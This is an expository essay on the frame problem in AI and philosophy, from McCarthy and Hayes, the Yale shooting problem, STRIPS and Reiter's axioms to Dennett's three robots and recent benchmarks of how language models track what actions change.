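# The Frame Problem and What It Shows about Knowledge in AI Systems

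## What the frame problem is and what it means to say that a machine knows something

The frame problem is the difficulty, in artificial intelligence and philosophy, of working out what else changes and what stays the same when one thing changes. When someone takes a cup out of a kitchen cupboard, the spoon resting in the cup moves with it. The teapot keeps its colour, the room keeps its temperature, the cupboard stays on the wall, and the list of things that stay the same could go on indefinitely. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, points out that a person who lifts one block off another does not stop to recall that the lower block is still as far from the Sun as it was.

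People rely on many everyday facts without thinking about them. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett listed some that a person needs to get right when making a midnight snack: beer that is in the glass is no longer in the bottle, a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread with the knife, and mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. Dennett argued that people notice this knowledge when they try to program a machine to do the same job, because the machine starts with no information about the world and somebody must either put in each fact or arrange for the machine to learn it.

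The problem arose from an attempt to program a machine in this way. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969) described a program that would hold its beliefs as sentences in a logical language, look for a plan that it could prove would reach its goal, and then carry out the plan. One of their examples was a plan to make a telephone call by looking up a number and then dialling it. They wrote down the obvious facts: the caller has a telephone and a phone book, the other person is at home and appears in the book, and dialling the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. The proof failed because it did not follow from these premises that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home.

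McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding both facts to the description of looking up a number, an addition they called "quite ad hoc". They also saw that each action might need a statement, later called a frame axiom, about each property it leaves alone. A machine with 100 possible actions in a world with 1,000 changeable properties could therefore need close to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them trivial. The word "frame" comes from one of the two remedies they sketched, in which the programmer attaches a set of properties to a frame and states only which of them each action changes. The rest are presumed to stay the same. McCarthy's short definition of the problem, in *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), is "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs".

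A year after the original paper, Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, was already using the term for the difficulty of maintaining a suitable informational "frame of reference" at each stage of solving a problem, which is much broader than the example of telephones and phone books. Philosophers broadened the term again from the late 1970s. Dennett did so openly and apologized to McCarthy and Hayes for taking it over.

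### Three problems under one name

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the logical frame problem, which is how to state formally what an action does not change without writing a separate rule for each unchanged fact. It is a problem for whoever writes the description. The natural remedy is a general default, called the law of inertia, that a property persists unless there is reason to think something has changed it. Building this default into a formal logic proved hard, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

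Suppose a robot has the law of inertia and takes the cup out of the cupboard. It records the cup's new position and leaves its other records unchanged. Its record of the spoon is now false, since the spoon moved with the cup. The updating problem is how a thinker settles which of its other beliefs must change when it learns one new thing. *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow, 2013) illustrates it with a ball that moves across a room. Whether an observer must revise any beliefs about where the other objects stand in relation to one another depends on whether the ball knocked something over. No list written beforehand can settle this. Chow also quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that a thinker's standing beliefs have to accommodate every new state of affairs, whoever or whatever brought it about.

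The relevance problem, which philosophers also call the epistemological frame problem, is the problem of how a thinker finds the beliefs that matter to a decision without examining all the others. Chow's example is the question of whether there is beer in a friend's fridge. The result of tonight's football match, though seemingly unrelated, matters a great deal to someone who believes that the friend's favourite team was playing and that the friend drinks too much whenever that team wins. A system with a few dozen beliefs could check them one at a time. A person has far too many for that, yet people usually think of roughly the right things without noticing that they are doing it. Chow distinguishes the demand that the search finish in time from the demand that it find beliefs that really are relevant. A shortcut can meet the first demand without meeting the second.

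Updating can be seen as one case of relevance, since the robot with the cup has to notice that its belief about the spoon bears on what it has just done. Relevance also comes up where nothing has changed, as when somebody planning a dinner has to remember that one guest cannot eat nuts. Solving the logical problem does not solve the relevance problem. Dennett, whose story of three robots and a bomb illustrates this difficulty, imagines a machine that has every fact about the effects of its actions and the correct probability of each. It would still have to find the one fact that mattered in time to use it. Dennett compares it to a walking encyclopedia that goes over a cliff despite all it contains about cliffs and gravity.

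McCarthy and Hayes had made much the same distinction. They divided intelligence into a representation of the world, from which the solutions to problems follow, and a mechanism that uses the representation to find those solutions and decide what to do. They said their paper dealt only with the representation. This division partly explains why logicians can regard the frame problem as nearly solved while many philosophers regard it as open, since the logicians are mostly discussing the representation and the philosophers the mechanism.

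### Saying that a machine knows its surroundings

All three problems are about what a system knows or believes, so they raise the question of what those words mean when the system is a machine. The answer was fairly simple for the program that McCarthy and Hayes imagined. Its knowledge consisted of the sentences in its memory and whatever it could prove from them, and anyone could check whether it contained a certain fact by printing out the sentences.

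People usually explain what a system does by what it knows, without looking inside it, much as they do with one another. Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to turn this habit into a precise idea in *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers already described a single computer at several levels, as voltages, as logic circuits, and as a program that manipulates symbols. Newell proposed a higher level, the knowledge level, which describes a system by its goals and what it knows and leaves out its inner workings. A single law governs behaviour at this level: if the system knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is then whatever an observer has to ascribe to the system for its behaviour to follow from this law.

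When a chess program that is ahead lets the same position recur until the game is drawn, an onlooker might say that the program doesn't know about repetition. This explains the draw by a goal, winning, and a missing piece of knowledge. It doesn't mention code, but it is still a substantial claim. Newell takes it to mean that the program's current processes, working on its current data, could not have found the move that avoids the draw, however long they ran. If somebody rearranges the program and it begins to avoid such draws, Newell presumes that the programmer has added the missing knowledge.

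A program that knows about repetition need not contain a sentence about it. For Newell, the program needs some combination of stored data and processes that lets it act as that knowledge would require, and no single part of the combination is the knowledge. Newell acknowledged that such descriptions are rough. They predict well that a person will find the way to the bedroom at home, but predict poorly whether a person will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. Newell also insisted that the levels of a computer system are "not just a point of view", and proposed the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could be wrong. Newell contrasted this with the view of Dennett, who had arrived at a very similar idea but, in Newell's reading, made the levels depend on the observer.

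Recent work takes up both versions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers also asks for an account of the internal mechanism, and he is willing to use weaker terms than "belief" to get one. A thermostat may not believe anything in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and one can say so without first deciding whether thermostats have minds. "The machine knows where the cup is" can therefore be a modest claim or a very ambitious one. At its most modest, it means that the machine has some internal state that varies with the cup's position and guides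 what the machine does.

Under the projection thesis, the knowledge need not even be in the machine. If a robot crosses a room without touching the chairs and an onlooker says that it knows where they are, this knowledge belongs to the onlooker's description of the robot's behaviour, not to the robot. Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, drew on robots of that period to suggest that most existing models of thinking should count as an observer's descriptions, not as mechanisms inside the agent that cause its behaviour. Someone who holds the thesis can still accept that the robot avoids the chairs and that something inside it is responsible.

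Similar claims are now common about chat assistants. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that readers supply the meaning of the systems' output, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that the systems have the intentionality, the capacity to be about something, that people attribute to them. The second claim is weaker, since the systems could have intentionality even if there is no strong evidence for it.

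### Why the surroundings have to change

Two robots fetch cups in the same kitchen. One keeps track of where the cups are. The other moves its gripper to a fixed point above the second shelf, where the cups have always stood. On an ordinary day, an observer can't tell the robots apart, and at the knowledge level both can be described as wanting a cup and knowing where to find one. If somebody moves the cups to the top shelf, the first robot reaches higher to get one, while the second still reaches for the second shelf and grasps nothing.

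Novel evidence, meaning facts or situations outside those for which a system was built, trained or first observed, can help show whether the system knows something. Dennett makes the same point about people. We satisfy ourselves that someone making a midnight snack is intelligent by asking what they would have done in other circumstances. Would they have done the same if told that the turkey was poisoned, or if the knife had been too fragile to spread mayonnaise? Surprise is another sign. A snack-making robot with expectations about its kitchen should react when it finds that the mayonnaise has set like concrete or that a prankster has glued the beer glass to the shelf, whereas a robot that merely runs through a routine will carry on.

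A single failure does not prove that a system never had the knowledge, because people also overlook things when they have all the information they need. Success in a new situation also proves little if that situation resembles the old ones in whatever respect the system depends on. For example, if the prankster had moved the cups only a few centimetres along the same shelf, a gripper with a wide enough reach would have hidden the difference between the two robots.

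### Programs with rules and programs without them

A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict text, and chat assistants and many software agents run on one. The network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it predicts what comes next in a passage. During training, the developers' software feeds it passages from an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually followed more probable. The developers then refine the network for particular tasks in a stage called post-training, which accounts for a growing part of recent improvement, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. In the kind of program for which McCarthy and Hayes posed their problem, somebody had to write down that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and could later find that line and correct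 it. Nobody writes such a line for a language model. If the model has anything that serves the same purpose, it formed during training. Chalmers suggests that a model's lasting beliefs would lie in its weights, and the beliefs in play at a given moment in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes a text.

McCarthy and Hayes chose to build machines that manipulate explicit facts. They acknowledged the risks that people may only think they use facts, and that some systems might pass every behavioural test of intelligence without being organised that way. They also mentioned that simulating natural selection on a computer could produce machine intelligence without its builders having to understand it, and they thought this approach dangerous for that reason. Training a network to predict text differs from simulated evolution, but it can also produce abilities that the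 builders cannot explain.

The logical frame problem does not arise in its original form for a language model, which has no written rules of action to keep short. The updating problem and the relevance problem do arise, at least as questions about behaviour. One such question is whether a model, told that the cup is now on the table, goes on to write as if the spoon were there too. *ProRAC* (2025), a paper on reasoning about actions, uses the name "frame problem" for lapses in which a model loses track of the state of an object. It is much harder to be sure that a test is new for a language model than for the cup-fetching robot, whose designer can say which shelves it has encountered before. A language model's training text describes more kitchens than anyone could list, and it may contain questions very similar to one that someone has just made up.

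## The Yale shooting problem and the logic of what an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes wrote their telephone example in the situation calculus, a logical notation for a world that changes only when somebody acts. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025). A situation is a stage in the history of the world, and an action leads from one situation to the next. The first situation is called S0. The expression do(load, S0) stands for the situation after somebody loads a gun in S0, and do(wait, do(load, S0)) stands for the situation after they then wait. A fluent is a property that can differ from one situation to another, such as the colour of a box or whether a gun is loaded.

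Two actions are enough to produce the frame problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program has one rule that painting an object gives it the new colour and another that moving an object puts it in the new place. Somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. To get the obvious answer, the programmer has to add two frame axioms: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting an object doesn't change its position.

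The number of frame axioms grows quickly. Suppose a program can paint, move, heat or open a box, and tracks the box's colour, position, temperature, weight, contents and whether the lid is open. Four actions and six properties make 24 pairs. Each action changes one property, so four pairs need an effect rule and the other 20 need a frame axiom. Adding the box's owner as a seventh property, which none of these actions affects, requires four more frame axioms. In general, M actions that each change k out of N properties need M × (N − k) frame axioms, which is close to M × N when k is small compared with N.

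### STRIPS and the robot Shakey

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s to move around a few rooms and push boxes. Its planning program, STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, used no frame axioms. STRIPS kept a record of the current state and attached three lists to each action: the conditions that must hold beforehand, the facts to delete and the facts to add. To push a box from the door to the window, the robot has to be next to the box. Afterwards STRIPS deletes the fact that the box is at the door and adds the fact that it is at the window. Any recorded fact that is on neither list stays as it was, so the new state is the old state minus the delete list plus the add list. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this formula.

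The work required therefore depends only on what changes. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, later named this the "sleeping dog" strategy, since the program leaves its records alone unless it has a reason to change them. STRIPS contains no sentence saying that pushing a box leaves its colour unchanged, but on Newell's account it can still know this through its data and updating procedure together.

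The strategy works only if the lists are complete. If they leave out a smaller box on top of the one Shakey pushes, the same problem arises as with the spoon in the cup. The assumption that other things stay the same is also built into the procedure that updates the record, so the program can't use it as a premise in a proof. Such a premise would help a program work out, for example, what must have happened earlier for a gun to be empty now.

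### Circumscription and the Yale shooting problem

Logicians therefore wanted to write down the law of inertia. Classical logic makes this difficult because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a set of sentences proves that a red object is still red after somebody moves it, they still prove it after the programmer adds that the mover dropped the object into blue paint. Writing the exception into the rule doesn't help much, because the program would then have to prove that nobody had dropped the object into paint before it could apply the rule. It would also have to rule out every other exception, and the list of exceptions has no natural end.

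People can withdraw a conclusion when they learn something new. A student who meets an adviser every Thursday expects to meet next Thursday too, but drops that expectation on hearing that the adviser will be away. In the 1970s and 1980s several researchers devised nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, starts from a rule of persistence under which a property that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that property in that situation. Circumscription then keeps the abnormal cases to a minimum.

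In logic, a model is a complete way for things to be that makes all the axioms true. A model is minimal if any other model that lacks one of its abnormalities contains a new one. A conclusion follows by circumscription only if it is true in every minimal model. McCarthy expected ordinary facts to persist in all minimal models, because a model in which a box changes colour for no reason would contain an unnecessary abnormality.

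Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this out on a very short story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person with it. Their theory has four axioms:

1. The person is alive in S0.
2. After a load event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, a shoot event leaves the person dead, and it is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive.
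4. A property that holds in a situation still holds after an event, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that property in that situation.

S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. Without circumscription, the axioms prove only that the person is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1. With circumscription, one can work forward from S0. Nothing makes loading abnormal with respect to being alive, so the person is alive in S1. Nothing makes waiting abnormal either, so in S2 the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 now applies, and the person is dead in S3. This model has the outcome everybody expects, and its only abnormality is the death when the gun is fired.

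One can also work backward from the end, assuming that the shot is not abnormal with respect to the person's being alive. Then, by axiom 3, the gun was not loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1 by axiom 2, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. The gun has come unloaded during the wait, the shot does nothing, and the person is alive in S3. This model also satisfies all four axioms and has one abnormality.

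| | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected model | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unexpected model | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | the wait unloads the gun |

No model has fewer abnormalities than these two. If there were none, the gun would stay loaded until S2, and axiom 3 would then make the shot abnormal. Circumscription can't choose between the two models because neither one's set of abnormalities contains the other's. It does exclude some other models, such as one in which the person drops dead during the wait. The gun would still be loaded in that model, so axiom 3 would still make the shot abnormal, and the death during the wait would be a second, unnecessary abnormality. But the theory implies only that the person is either alive or dead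 in S3.

It can be right for a logic to stay undecided. Hanks and McDermott give the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, these rules alone don't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist. In the shooting story, however, people have no doubt that the person dies. The axioms give a reason for the person to die and none for the gun to come unloaded, but circumscription only compares sets of abnormalities, without regard to what causes them. Hanks and McDermott showed that the same problem arises in Raymond Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, as well as in McCarthy's circumscription.

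Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, proposed preferring the models in which abnormalities come as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, because the shot comes after the wait. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that this preference would be less sensible if several years passed before the shot, since somebody might well have unloaded the gun by then. It also gives wrong answers about the past. In an example by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, somebody parks a car and later finds it gone, and a preference for late changes implies that the theft happened just before the owner came back.

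Vladimir Lifschitz, another logician, extended circumscription so that someone writing a theory could specify which abnormalities to minimise first. Hanks and McDermott doubted that this explained anything. They argued that the writer must already know the right answer to choose the right order, so the real theory of the reasoning is the writer's preference for one kind of model, and the logical axiom only records that preference. By 1989 the problem had drawn a "flurry of responses", as Baker and Ginsberg put it in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*. Their own solution is based on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

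### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published a solution that needs no nonmonotonic logic. The title of the paper called it "a simple solution (sometimes)". For each property F, the author of the theory collects every condition under which an action makes F true, written γ⁺, and every condition under which an action makes F false, written γ⁻. The author then assumes that F never changes in any other way. Provided that no action makes F both true and false at once, all of this fits into a single successor state axiom:

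F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In words, F holds after action a exactly when a makes F true, or when F held already and a does not make it false. For the shooting story, if firing empties the gun, the axioms are:

loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)

alive(do(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

The axiom for "alive" has no γ⁺ because no action in the story brings anyone back to life. After loading, the gun is loaded and the person is alive. Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so both facts still hold afterward. Shooting the loaded gun then kills the person. The axiom for "loaded" does not list waiting as a cause of unloading, which rules out the model in which the gun comes unloaded during the wait.

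A theory of this kind needs one axiom for each property, plus one for each action stating when it can be carried out. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that makes 1,100 axioms instead of almost 100,000. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) still defines a theory of action by one successor state axiom for each fluent.

Reiter's method works only if the person writing the axioms has listed every cause of change. Suppose that a friend secretly removes the cartridge during the wait. The axioms still entail that the gun is loaded, as a theorem rather than a default that the program could withdraw. If the program then inspects the gun and records that it is empty, it has a contradiction. To fix this, the author must add an "unload" action and rewrite the axiom for "loaded". Reiter's method therefore treats the law of inertia as a default only while a person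 is writing the axioms, which are ordinary monotonic logic once finished.

Whose knowledge, then, is the list? The program does contain it. Anyone who prints out its sentences will find that only loading and shooting affect whether a gun is loaded, so this is not a case of an observer reading knowledge into a machine that has none. But the two-way arrow also expresses the judgement that the list is complete. That judgement came from a person who had thought about guns and decided that nothing else in the story mattered. The program has no grounds for it and no way of doubting it. A person who came across the missing cartridge would simply conclude that someone had unloaded the gun, even if they had never considered the possibility before. (Fodor questioned an even more basic assumption, that most things stay the same, because whether this is true depends on which properties one counts.)

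### Indirect effects and unlisted conditions

The "sometimes" in Reiter's title matters most where actions have indirect effects, which come about only by way of other facts. Accounting for these effects is called the ramification problem. One example is the spoon that moves with the cup. Another, from *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025), is that whatever moves a monkey also moves the banana it is holding. With successor state axioms, the axiom for the banana's position has to list every action that can move the monkey. When chains of dependence are long, these lists become as hard to complete as the frame axioms were. Logicians have therefore developed action languages, in which the author can state once that a held banana is wherever the monkey is, and the program works out the consequences.

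The qualification problem is that an action succeeds only if many conditions hold, and nobody can list them all. Axiom 3 of the shooting story makes a shot from a loaded gun fatal, with no exception for a jammed trigger, damp powder, a missed shot or a bulletproof vest. Each exception is easy to add, but there is always another. A planner that ignores such conditions will sometimes rely on actions that fail, but if it had to prove that all of them hold, it could never act.

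### Tests of language models

A programmer can have a language model write the list. Ishay and Lee gave a model a puzzle in English and had it write down the relevant common sense, such as that crossing a river in a boat changes where the boat is. The model then translated this into an action language and revised the result based on what a logic program computed from it. The method got half of 30 puzzles right without human help, many of the 30 being variations on the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. The rest needed two or three corrections each on average. The knowledge in such a list comes from the model's training rather than from a programmer, but a person may still have to notice what is missing.

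Other researchers leave out the logic program and ask a language model directly what happens. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) was the fullest early test of this kind. It uses eight puzzle worlds from planning competitions, such as one where a hand stacks blocks and one where a robot carries balls between rooms, with the rules translated into English. Each question is about the outcome of a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions from a given starting state. Planning and logic programs supplied the sequences and the correct answers. The test set has 3,498 questions, of which 2,195 are true-or-false and the rest require free-form answers.

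Handa and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the whole set. The average scores were:

| Type of question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Properties of one object | 73.55% |
| The complete state | 65.63% |
| Which actions are possible | 58.73% |
| Effects of an action | 62.38% |
| Questions answered with a number | 33.16% |
| Combinations of these | 51.19% |

One result bears directly on the logical frame problem. As the sequences of actions grew longer, the models did worse on facts that no action in these worlds can change, such as which rooms connect, while their performance on facts that actions change directly stayed about the same. Handa and colleagues suspect that the models lose track of details that the story never mentions again. If so, a model that gets a doorway wrong has failed to retrieve a fact rather than inferred that the doorway moved.

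To test ramifications, Handa and colleagues added indirect effects of their own to the familiar worlds. For example, a block was "stable" if it was on the table and had nothing on top of it. On the free-answer questions, GPT-4o got none right, and o1-preview, an early model built for step-by-step reasoning, got 18.4%. These figures are imprecise because the reported margins of error imply only 38 questions, of which o1-preview answered seven correctly. On the true-or-false versions, GPT-4o scored between 57% and 81%, where guessing would give about 50%. Handa and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have met the original puzzles in training and repeated the effects it remembered. That would explain why it often failed to mention the added properties even though the instructions described them.

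*ProRAC* (November 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on the same benchmark and two others, and traced their typical errors to the three classical problems. In frame errors, a model changed the state of an object unrelated to the action, or left an affected object unchanged. In a ramification error, a model moved the top block of a stack to the table but did not mark the block underneath as clear. In qualification errors, a model missed that the conditions for an action were met, or added conditions and judged a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to this last error.

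The paper does not count how often each type occurred, and the match with the classical problems is loose. The qualification problem is about conditions that nobody has listed, whereas these puzzles list them all. A model that adds a condition is wrong in the puzzle but might be right in a real warehouse. *ProRAC* also reports labelling errors in ActionReasoningBench, possibly systematic ones. The researchers corrected the errors they found but could not check every question, so the scores above are approximate.

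The paper's remedy resembles what STRIPS did for Shakey. It makes a separate request to the language model for each action and has the model write out the complete new state before the next action. In one puzzle world, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the effects of actions from 45.5% to 91.3%. But in a world with a long list of connected places, GPT-4o's accuracy on the complete state fell from 80% to 53%.

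Newer models score much higher, at least in planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks in a formal language descended from STRIPS and checked every plan with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner 234, GPT-5 205 and GPT-3.5 none. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. It recognised some of the puzzles by their structure alone, which may have helped, but it did nearly as well as before on the four it never recognised. Some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and a model can't produce a valid plan that long without keeping fairly good track of what each step leaves unchanged.

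Games written in the Game Description Language can test whether a model assumes a law of inertia that the rules don't supply. In this language, a fact becomes false on the next turn unless a rule carries it over, so the rules must include a frame axiom for everything that persists. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, had four models work out the next state in 35 such games. Gemini 2.5 Pro was exactly right 95.6% of the time after one move and 73.4% after five. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B did less well.

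In some versions of checkers, the rules carry over only the black squares, so a correct simulator drops the white squares after the first move. The two Gemini models often kept them. In a game about farming, the written rules omit that buying one kind of goods means losing another kind that the player holds. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission when the researchers asked about it, but in the test the models played as if the rule were there, without mentioning it. Both errors would make sense in a real game or on a real farm. They suggest that the models have something that works like a law of inertia, and that they apply it even where the written rules require them not to.

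Carrying facts over is easier than working out what an action changes, as *EnvSimBench* (2026) illustrates. It has language models simulate an environment in which an agent acts. With step-by-step reasoning, seven models scored 99 to 100% on the resulting configuration when the action changed nothing, but only 19 to 25% when it changed something. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. A program that always copied the old configuration would match them on the unchanged cases without using any information about what the action does.

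The form of the question also affects how much a model seems to know. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The models succeeded about 16% of the time on average when they had to list every possible action, but were right about 82% of the time when they only had to judge a proposed answer true or false. Reasoning step by step, Qwen3.5-27B gave the effects of an action correctly in 76.2% of cases and the full list of possible actions in 39.2%.

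Huang and colleagues also examined the Qwen3.5 models with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. On questions about the effects of actions, the probe distinguished valid answers from invalid ones 88% of the time. In 45% of cases the probe was right and the model's own verdict was wrong, so the network contained information that would have settled the question, but that information did not determine the verdict.

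The model's answer may not determine what it does. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied agents built on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In their tasks, a lock restricted which commands an agent could issue, and later events could change the lock. When such an event made an agent's earlier notes wrong, the agent hardly reacted unless it reasoned afresh before acting. Giving it an accurate table of the current state did not have the same effect. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers about the lock tended to reflect the outdated state, and its answers and actions depended on different parts of the text it had received. Such an agent's answers about the lock are therefore a limited guide to what it will do.

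## Dennett's three robots and the problem of deciding what is relevant

Dennett opens "Cognitive Wheels" with a story about three robots. The designers build each new robot to correct the previous one's mistake. Each robot must retrieve its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off.

The first robot, R1, finds the room and the key. It works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out too, and it does this in good time. But the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this fact in its memory but never concludes that the bomb will come out too.

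The designers decide that their next robot, R1D1, the robot-deducer, must work out the side effects of its actions as well as the effects it intends. It comes up with the same plan and begins to deduce what else would follow. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb explodes.

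The third robot, R2D1, tags each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The designers find it sitting outside the room and shout at it to do something. It answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and that it puts each one on a list as soon as it finds it. The bomb goes off again.

Newell's account of knowledge treats the first two robots differently. R1's program considers only intended effects, so it would never have discovered that the bomb was coming, however long it ran. By Newell's test, R1 did not know this. R1D1 had the same facts and a procedure that would eventually have reached the conclusion, so Newell would have to say that it did know, even though it also lost its battery. The knowledge level leaves out how long a system takes to use what it knows. Dennett thinks this time matters a great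 deal, because a creature that could solve any problem if it had a million years would not be intelligent.

### Why a list of things to ignore does not help

R2D1 does more work than R1D1. It has to deduce each implication, judge whether it is relevant, and then file it. Suppose pulling the wagon has 100,000 implications and each step takes a hundredth of a second. R1D1, which only deduces the implications, would need about 17 minutes, and R2D1 would need about 50.

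Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, had made the same point about logic in a passage Dennett quotes. Classical logic is monotonic, so a program with extra axioms about relevance can still derive all the unwanted theorems, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

The designers cannot spare the robot this work by drawing up the list beforehand, because no fixed list is right for every situation. In *Framing the Frame Problem*, Lormand (1991) points out that the number of times the wheels turn could be crucial if their squeaking sets off the bomb, and that the colour of the walls could matter if the paint hides the door. What is relevant also depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard,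 it matters more that it can now reach the part of the shelf where the cup stood.

Dennett concludes that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows and work with a well-chosen part of it, selected without examining the rest. He does not suggest how to build such a robot.

### A problem that philosophers had missed

Dennett calls this a "new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers could have noticed but didn't. His main example of a philosopher who missed it is David Hume, who explained people's expectations as habits in the eighteenth century. A child who gets a spanking whenever she reaches into the cookie jar soon stops reaching. On Hume's account, she stops because the idea of taking a cookie has become linked in her mind to the idea of pain.

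Hume takes it for granted that ideas have effects that suit their meanings. He can therefore say that the idea of pain makes her hold back, rather than recite a poem or spin on one foot, because those responses would be absurd given what pain is. Somebody who is building a mind has to produce the suitable effects. Dennett compares philosophers who skip this step to people who claim to know how a magician saws a woman in half, and explain that the magician only appears to do it.

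Dennett uses the example of making a midnight snack to show how much knowledge an ordinary task requires and how easily it is overlooked. The task seems to take almost no thought, and introspection won't reveal the facts it depends on, so he asks what any agent would have to know, consciously or not, to do it. He estimates that people know trillions of such things, including that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest. A brain can't store them all as separate sentences, and it can't derive them from a few axioms when needed because most of them don't follow from one another. An agent therefore needs both the right knowledge and a way of storing it that lets the agent find the relevant part in time.

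Some people thought the frame problem was only the old problem of induction, which is how past experience can justify expectations about the future. Dennett replied by imagining a version of R1D1 that has the correct probability of every effect. The 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon is then one of a great many, including the 0.999996 probability that there will be no live elephants in the room. The philosopher James Fetzer still classed the frame problem as a case of induction, because both are about justifying some predictions over others. His description fits the question of whether a robot may assume that things stay as they were, but it doesn't fit R1D1, because all of R1D1's predictions are justified.

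In *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, McCarthy (1980) also suggested that the study of how to represent everyday knowledge was probably a proper subject for philosophy. He imagined a news report that three people at a research centre in California were scalded to death when one of them knocked over a cup of coffee. Readers can tell that this is impossible without measuring the coffee. McCarthy thought that the facts they use did not belong to psychology, since a robot would need the same ones, or to physics as it then stood, which required only that its laws give the right answer from accurate measurements.

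### Cognitive wheels

Wheels are very useful, yet no large animal has them. One likely reason is that blood vessels and other supply lines can't easily connect an axle to a wheel that spins freely around it. Dennett calls a proposal about how thinking works a "cognitive wheel" if it is profoundly unlike anything in biology, however clever it may be as technology.

Dennett suspected that all existing proposals for dealing with the frame problem were cognitive wheels. He found it hard to imagine, for instance, that the steps of McCarthy's circumscription matched anything people do when they use common sense. If they don't, then all we learn about people from circumscription is that they jump to conclusions and ignore things, which everybody already knew.

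Minsky and the computer scientist Roger Schank had instead proposed storing outlines of typical situations, which Minsky called frames (a separate use of the word) and Schank called scripts. A program with a suitable outline checks the usual things and assumes the rest. Dennett granted that this often works well while events follow the outline or a variation the designer expected. When they don't, the program can't recover by itself, and the designer has to add a provision for each such case. People use stereotypes too, but they have some deeper understanding to fall back on.

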